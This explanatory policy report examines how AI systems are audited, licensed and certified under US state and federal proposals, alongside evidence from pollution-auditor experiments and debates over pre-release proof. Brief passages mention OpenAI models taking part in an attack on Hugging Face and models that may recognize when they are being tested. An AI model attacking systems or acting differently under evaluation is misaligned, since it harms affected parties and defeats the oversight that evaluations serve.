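| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the act, and the company's internal controls | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that volunteer | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | No |
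| Virginia study | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No |

California's SB 813 departs furthest from the model that inspired it. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, names Fathom as the bill's source. That version would have created a state commission on AI safety. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the August 24 amendments that removed the commission and the state's duty to develop safety standards. California will therefore set criteria for evaluators by 2028, but it will not set outcomes for AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must also announce that its criteria do not endorse any AI system.

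The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit a company in which they have a compromising interest, or seek a job there during the audit. Auditors who hope to work for the company later also have a reason to assess it leniently. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but CalMatters' summary of the final law does not mention this.

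Connecticut's pilot is closer to Fathom's idea, because the state sets the standards and up to five approved IVOs apply them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia was more cautious. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* orders a study, due on November 1, 2026, of whether IVOs are feasible there. The study covers whether measurable indicators of risk exist at all, a question the other states largely left to their agencies and evaluators.

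Companies can generally choose and pay their own evaluators. California's independent verification organizations may charge a market rate to the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, who must be financially independent of the developer, presumably except for the fee.

The industry disagreed about California's laws. BSA called a state-specific system premature, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

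### Following a safety plan and helping users

Suppose the developer of the model behind the health chatbot publishes a safety plan that promises to test whether each new model can help make biological weapons. An Illinois auditor could confirm from the test report and interviews with staff that the company had kept its promise. Like a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, this finding would concern the company's procedures. An evaluator would have to follow families, as in the trials described earlier, to find out how the chatbot affects its users.

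Most of the new laws concern compliance audits. Illinois requires an audit of whether a developer complies with its AI safety law, including the duty to follow the developer's own published plan (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California defines the audits it regulates as checks of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Neither state requires anyone to measure whether users are better off.

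Compliance audits are still useful because a company under commercial pressure may skip a test it promised to run, and an auditor can usually find out whether it ran the test. But each company writes its own plan. The Illinois act lists subjects the plan must cover, including the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, and lets the developer choose that level, so a company can write a plan that is easy to follow. The act also addresses catastrophes, so the auditor would have no reason to read the chatbot's answers about fevers, and the health company is too small to be covered.

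The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

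This warning is more serious because an audit can count in court. In California, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a parent sued because the chatbot had told them to wait, the health company might present an audit showing that it had followed its release procedure. A careful judge would see that the audit did not test the advice, but it would still give the company's defense some support.

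### The case for certifying outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou et al.) bases its case for certifying outcomes on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

Suppose a careful health chatbot is worth $10 a month to a family and a careless one is worth $4. If half the chatbots are careful and nobody can tell which, a family will pay about $7 for either. A company that spends $8 a month per family on being careful loses money and leaves the market, so only the careless chatbots remain. If a certificate reliably identified the careful chatbots, their makers could charge $10.

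Voluntary disclosure does not solve this problem, they argue, because a company that documents its product's faults gives competitors and plaintiffs a list of them, a risk it can avoid by keeping quiet. Investors can't easily solve it either. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

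Honest companies might want certification for this reason. But the certificate has to track outcomes closely enough that a careless company can't get one, which requires slow and expensive trials. If certifiers checked only procedures, families would be paying $10 for a certificate that a careless company could get with good paperwork.

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a defined service, including its version, purpose, users, data sources, connected tools and human oversight, and to list what the evaluator left out. A finding should not apply to a developer or brand as a whole, or transfer automatically to another setting, because performance and risk depend on how people configure and use a system. For example, a system that tells parents to "call the nurse line" gives useful advice only in towns that have one.

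The obvious objection is cost, since a company that sells to 50 hospitals might need 50 evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the cost by reserving IVOs for uses where the risk justifies them. The same model might need an IVO when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Because they use the word "automatically", an evaluator could also argue that two hospitals are similar enough to share a finding. Several of the researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they would gain from a larger market for evaluations, but the medical trials support their main point.

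### Licenses under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two national checks. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to hire an outsider each year to audit whether they follow their own safety plan. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed IVO to assess, at least every six months, whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. This goes further than Illinois, because an IVO could fail a company that had followed a weak plan. The IVO would still weigh catastrophic risk against anticipated benefits, so it would not have to measure effects on ordinary users.

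To get a license, an organization would submit its proposed tests and metrics, its method for keeping them up to date, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting faults. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every part of this plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

The bill by the U.S. House of Representatives also lists the grounds on which the Under Secretary must revoke a license:

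- the IVO's plan is misleading, or the IVO seriously departs from it
- the IVO loses its independence from the industry
- technology has made its methods obsolete
- models it verified turn out not to meet the standard
- it fails to meet its other duties under the act

An IVO can keep its license after a model fails if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a strong reason to document the problems they find.

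However, revocation may come too late to deter careless work. Suppose an IVO approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and only a catastrophe would expose the mistake. The mistake has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed for ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Whether evaluators feared such checks would depend on how often the government used them.

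Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A negligent IVO would therefore risk only its license. Some protection is probably necessary to attract any evaluators, because few organizations could insure against a billion-dollar disaster.

An IVO could not stop a release by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. For lesser faults, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. The bill leaves the question of when a developer must make the corrections to later regulations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed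 in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), considers a duty to make corrections essential. She expects evaluations to become "a checkbox exercise" without it and other measures, such as agreed standards of measurement.

OpenAI backed the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

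### Federal testing and an industry standards body

The Trump administration had begun to influence model releases directly in the weeks before the bill reached Congress. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it openly, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

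The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing that Congress has not authorized. The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. Its strongest point is that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what requirements a model must meet or whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

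Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement in July. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US-led body would examine the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cautioned that week-to-week decisions about the design would determine whether such a body worked.

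In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. By the end of the month, the companies had named it and had turned from federal oversight to a body of their own, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

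A purely voluntary body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a verdict. The body might also be too strict with smaller companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Cohere has a commercial interest in saying so, but a test that costs millions of dollars would be a much heavier burden for Cohere than for Google.

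### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. State rules already required the plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution.

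The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a different system, which changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant
- engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

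Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for chimney particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

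This is unusually strong evidence because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It also suggests that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from the effect of repeating the measurements.

### How far the result applies to AI

The incentive that the experiment changed also exists in AI evaluation. Let R be the future profit that an evaluator would lose by writing an unfavorable report, q the chance that someone exposes a false favorable one, and L the cost to the evaluator if that happens. An evaluator who cares only about money gains from a false report when

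R > q × L.

Suppose an honest report would cost an independent evaluator $5 million in lost future work, while being caught lying would cost it $20 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, lying has an expected cost of $2 million, so the evaluator does better financially by lying. The government could make honesty the better choice by raising the chance of exposure above 25%, or by assigning evaluators itself, so that an honest report would lose them almost no future work.

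California bars fees that depend on the result, but a company that gets a bad report can still hire a different evaluator next time. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because the developer chooses its IVO. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues that the bill lacks truly independent verification. Kalkar and colleagues would use a common fund to separate the companies' payments from the choice of evaluator. The fund's administrator could also pay a second IVO from a reserve to review a disputed finding, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated measurements.

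Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. The factories had a numerical limit, and two competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. But two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so a second opinion would not prove the first false. Gujarat also had many auditors who could replace one another, whereas only a few organizations can assess the most advanced models. The plants also had reason to fear the regulator once it had accurate readings. The experiment therefore applies best to narrow facts, such as whether a company ran a promised test or how often the health chatbot gives a wrong dose.

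Evaluators can depend on developers for computing power and models as well as money. METR, the nonprofit behind the programming trials, investigated an incident in which OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that the senator behind SB 813 reposted. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were biased, but OpenAI could make the next investigation much harder by refusing to provide credits.

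Evaluators and developers also tend to know one another. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen and others describing "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often share ideas about which AI risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random would not help if all the available ones overlooked the same problems. A team that included nurses and parents might notice problems with the health chatbot that a team of former AI developers would miss.

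### What evaluators need to see

An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. They divide the evidence an evaluator needs into upstream information, which the developer holds about how it built and tested the model, and downstream information about what happens when people use it.

For the health chatbot, upstream information includes the model's training methods, known errors and safeguards. An evaluator might also need to interview the developer's staff, or examine the model's internal states for signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. The health company holds the downstream information, such as its system prompt, conversation logs and complaints. But the two companies may not know what happened to the children, and if nobody kept records of this, a right of access would not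 help the evaluator find out.

A company that deploys someone else's model may be unable to give its evaluator the information they need. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give state auditors complete and timely data, which delayed their work. Kalkar and colleagues want laws that require developers to share upstream information with whoever evaluates a product built on their models.

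The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Developers could impose security rules on an IVO only if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect secrets. For the separate annual audit, developers could require auditors to read documents on the premises and could restrict note-taking, which would make a long technical record hard to check. Auditors would also depend on what the company had written down at the time. Germer wants companies to record their reasons when they make decisions, because a company asked six months later why it released a model may remember its reasons as better than they were.

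In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. This could reveal far more than a visit twice a year, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that the developers would still set the terms. They point to disputes that have already arisen over publishing results. They propose instead that the evaluator write down its questions, methods and required evidence before testing starts. An impartial authority would settle disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid verdict, so a company could not pass by refusing to cooperate.

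### What the public can check

Some secrecy is unavoidable. A report explaining how users had tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Evaluators also see trade secrets and, in the case of the health chatbot, private conversations about sick children.

Secrecy can hide the basis for an evaluator's verdict. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment. They could remove details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms" where reasonably necessary, although the assessment is largely about whether those mechanisms work. They would have to describe and justify each type of redaction. The Under Secretary could review a redaction if a federal or state attorney general thought it too broad, but members of the public could not request a review. The bill also exempts the government's copies of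 the assessments from freedom-of-information requests. A journalist could learn that an IVO had approved a model but might be unable to find out how many tests the IVO had run.

Kalkar and colleagues propose different versions of the report for different readers. The assessed company and the body that oversees IVOs would get the full report. Standards organizations would get anonymous results from many evaluations so they could see which methods fail. The public would get a statement of the result, the exact service and conditions it covers, and its limits. For the health chatbot, parents might read that the evaluator had tested questions about fever in English, but not questions about babies under three months old, and did not know what happened to the children afterwards.

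## Whether proof should come before release

A company can run trials and hire evaluators before or after it sells a product. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke in favor of doing so before. He said the White House was considering an order that would allow potentially dangerous AI models to be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026).

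The order that President Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much weaker. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The government's benchmarks cover cyber capabilities. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A chatbot that gave parents false information could pass either check, but the arguments about whether proof should come before release are much the same for safety, truth and benefit.

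### The argument for proof first

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose nobody knows whether a health chatbot helps or harms families. If the company has the burden, the chatbot stays off the market until the company has evidence that it helps, but if critics have it, the chatbot stays on the market until somebody proves harm. The evidence about most AI products is inconclusive, so who has the burden often determines whether a product is on the market.

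In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that companies should have to prove, at every stage of development and use, that their systems are not harmful. One reason for requiring this is that harm often falls on people who cannot judge the product. A parent can't check a chatbot's medical advice, and some people never chose the product. *The Evidence Ladder* gives the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect.

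Makers also hold most of the evidence. The health company has test results, complaints and millions of chat logs, while a parent has one conversation. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do.

Large-scale harm is also hard to undo. During the pandemic, British authorities used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades according to each school's past results. It lowered the grades of many students from less advantaged schools. Public anger forced the authorities to reverse the decision, but by then some students had lost opportunities.

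Supporters conclude that AI makers should have to prove their case before release, as drug companies do. The AI Now Institute notes that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. It calls drug regulation a "helpful guidepost" but does not necessarily want an FDA for AI, because AI rules would have to move faster.

Companies hold the evidence about their systems and users can't judge it, which is a good reason to make companies produce it, but they could do that after release too. The case for requiring proof before release depends mainly on harm being hard to undo, as it is with a missed case of meningitis but not with a dull wedding speech. *The Evidence Ladder* matches the evidence required to the stakes. The developer's own tests are enough for recommendations that people can ignore. A program that screens job applicants needs an outside audit and a monitored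 pilot, and one that decides who gets welfare also needs certification and continuing review. The health chatbot probably belongs with the welfare program, since a parent using it alone at midnight has no professional to overrule a bad answer.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objects that AI models are not like drugs, whose risks researchers can measure because their chemical properties are fixed. A language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developers can't predict all of its failures. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security".

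Supporters can reply that companies run drug trials because nobody can work out a drug's effects on patients from its chemistry alone. A trial of the health chatbot also wouldn't require a list of everything parents might ask, because the families in the trial would supply the questions. If developers can't predict their models' failures, that is also a reason not to release those models to millions of people at once. Lyons's objection is much stronger against certifying a general chatbot, which has no named use, or a model that its developer will replace before the trial ends.

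The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices with generative AI, so it has no finished method that others could copy for chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how it should evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The comparison also leaves out what makes the FDA accountable. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, points out that the FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and publishes its evaluations, and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. A leaked draft of the executive order instead had the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate models in secret. Under the final order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper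 proposes using independent research centers as assessors. These are faults in one order, and a law requiring proof before release could avoid them.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying approval can also kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, gives the example of beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe did, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that these and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. It argues that regulators are too cautious because people blame them when an approved drug does harm, but rarely notice the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one.

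Those estimates come from opponents of pre-approval, and they leave out the harm that caution prevents. In the early 1960s the FDA's caution kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off general sale in the United States. We now know that propranolol was worth having sooner and thalidomide was not, but regulators had to decide before they knew. A regulator reviewing the health chatbot would also have to decide before knowing whether it was worth releasing.

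Testing costs also favor large companies. A $5 million trial costs 50 cents per user for a company with 10 million users, but $100 per user for one with 50,000. Lyons notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, and that established companies can absorb such costs more easily than startups. The AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about complicated auditing schemes, and prefers simple prohibitions where possible. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests sharing test materials among small developers, which would make audits cheaper, but following thousands of families would still be expensive. Exempting small companies would relieve them of these costs but wouldn't protect parents, because a small company's chatbot can give the same bad advice as a large one's.

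### When a trial is worth the delay

An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a new system has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it produces 10 units of benefit a month, and a 30% chance of being bad, in which case it does 15 units of harm a month. If the company releases it at once, the expected value per month is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

Over a life of T months, that comes to 2.5T. Alternatively, the company could first run a six-month trial that always gives the right answer, and release the system only if it is good. The expected value is then

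0.7 × 10 × (T − 6) = 7(T − 6).

| Life of the product | Release at once, never correct | Trial first | Release at once, withdraw after six months if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 20 | 14 | 29 |
| 10 months | 25 | 28 | 43 |
| 15 months | 37.5 | 63 | 78 |
| 24 months | 60 | 126 | 141 |

If nobody ever corrects a bad release, the trial is worth running for any product that lasts longer than about 9.3 months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, but in this example even 10 months is long enough to justify the trial.

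However, real trials sometimes give the wrong result. If the trial rejected 20% of good systems and approved 20% of bad ones, the break-even life would rise to about 12.8 months, and many models would not last that long. The example also assumes that the trial costs nothing, that its participants gain and lose nothing, and that benefits and harms are the same every month.

The result depends most on the assumption that a bad product stays on sale for its whole life. In the last column, the company discovers the harm after six months and withdraws the product, and immediate release is better for every lifetime shown. The trial gives up six months of a possibly good product, worth 6 × 7 = 42 units on average. It prevents an average of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 units of harm for each month that a bad product would otherwise have stayed on sale. The trial is therefore better only if withdrawing a bad product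 would take more than 42/4.5 months, which is again about 9.3.

How quickly a company would discover the harm depends on the kind of harm. Pharmacists might notice within weeks that the health chatbot was giving wrong doses. It could take years to notice that students were learning less or that lonely people were withdrawing from their friends, and without a comparison group, people might never notice.

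Withdrawing a system quickly also doesn't prevent harm that is immediate and permanent. If a bad system did more than 140 units of such harm on its first day, the trial would be worth running however fast the company reacted, because 0.3 × 140 = 42. The argument for requiring proof before release is therefore strongest for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Pre-approval and free speech

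American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. Lawfare, a legal publication, recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to share an encryption algorithm. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused. A district court ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Critics think that requiring chatbots to be approved before release, as drugs are, would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

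Legal scholars disagree about whether AI outputs are speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that they are, and that treating them otherwise would let the government decide which answers AI may give. Salib argues that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when ChatGPT answers a question, because neither its developer nor its user has thought of or endorsed the answer.

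Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a bill that would restrict a model only if its developer could not certify that it was safe enough, meaning that nobody could reasonably expect it to help cause mass deaths or similar harm. The article argues that such a bill restricts model weights because of what they do, and that weights express far less than source code.

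This is a good defense of a rule against helping people make biological weapons, but a poor defense of a truth test, because an official would withhold approval from the health chatbot over the content of its answers. A benefit certificate based on late diagnoses would be easier to defend, since the verdict would depend on what happened to the children.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Some proposals already give courts a role. The Senate draft would let companies challenge a block in federal court. Anthropic has proposed a bill under which a block would need a judge's approval and a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026).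 Another common protection, a short deadline for the government's decision, would be hard to combine with a year-long trial of benefit.

### Alternatives to a single approval

Lawmakers have options other than requiring full proof before release or requiring none. The table shows what five of them would mean for the health company.

| Approach | What the company would have to do | What would remain unproved |
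|---|---|---|
| Certify one narrow claim | Prove before release that the chatbot gives correct doses for common medicines | Whether its other answers are right, and whether families are better off |
| Staged release | Start with a few families and expand only if results stay within set limits | Rare or slow harms, and effects on people unlike the first users |
| Mandatory monitoring | Record and report what happens to users after release | What would have happened to them without the chatbot |
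| Disclosure | Publish its tests and results, including failures | Whether the tests measured the right thing |
| Liability | Compensate families who prove that the chatbot harmed them | Almost everything until somebody sues, and harm that nobody can trace |

A narrow certificate is the only one of the five that requires proof before anyone uses the product. A small company can afford it, but parents may think it covers more than it does.

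Staged release needs stopping points that the company can't move later. *The Evidence Ladder* sets out a six-month pilot, limited to two business units, for a program that screens job applicants. Applicants and managers can opt out, and the employer checks each group's selection rate every week. If a group's rate stays below the agreed threshold for two weeks in a row, the employer has to pause the program for that type of job and investigate. Germany's provisional listings and Utah's acne pilot apply similar ideas in medicine.

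AI companies already release some models in stages, usually without saying publicly what would make them stop. Lyons praises Anthropic for giving its Mythos model to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, to improve their cyber defenses before any wider release. That was probably sensible, but it depended on one company's judgment, and a competitor could have decided differently. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was also a staged release, and in October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing such releases, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

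A staged release can also work as a randomised trial. If 20,000 families asked for the health chatbot and the company chose the first 10,000 by lottery, the families still waiting would be the comparison group. With groups of that size, the company could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.04 standard deviations, as long as the waiting families didn't use another chatbot. Rare harms would still be hard to find.

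Laws increasingly require monitoring after release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports can reveal a serious fault, but they don't show how many people the product helped. The AI Now Institute wants more, including an easy way for users to complain and yearly assessments by outsiders with full access to the data.

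Monitoring protects people only if someone can act on the results, and withdrawing a popular product causes problems too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the uncertainty and disruption for customers when the government acted against an Anthropic model already in use. A hospital that relied on the health chatbot would need a replacement the day it was withdrawn. Rules announced in advance about when and how a product must be withdrawn would give customers time to prepare a replacement.

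Disclosure costs little and helps people who can interpret the evidence. Few parents would read a trial report, but a hospital, an insurer or a journalist might. Disclosure rules still don't avoid the constitutional dispute. Lawfare reports that xAI sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish a general description of their training data.

Lyons prefers liability because each lawsuit provides information about which designs and uses cause harm, and industry standards can develop from that information. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. How much fault a person must prove is still disputed. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) describes a federal appeal over a Minnesota law on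 AI-made nude images. The law holds companies liable regardless of what they knew or intended.

Ordinary liability puts the burden of proof back on the people least able to meet it. If only one harmed family in ten could prove that the chatbot was to blame, the company would pay for 1.5 of the 15 units of harm that a bad product does each month, and might profit from keeping it on sale. A court could reduce this problem by making the company hand over its logs, or by presuming that the chatbot was at fault if the company had kept none.
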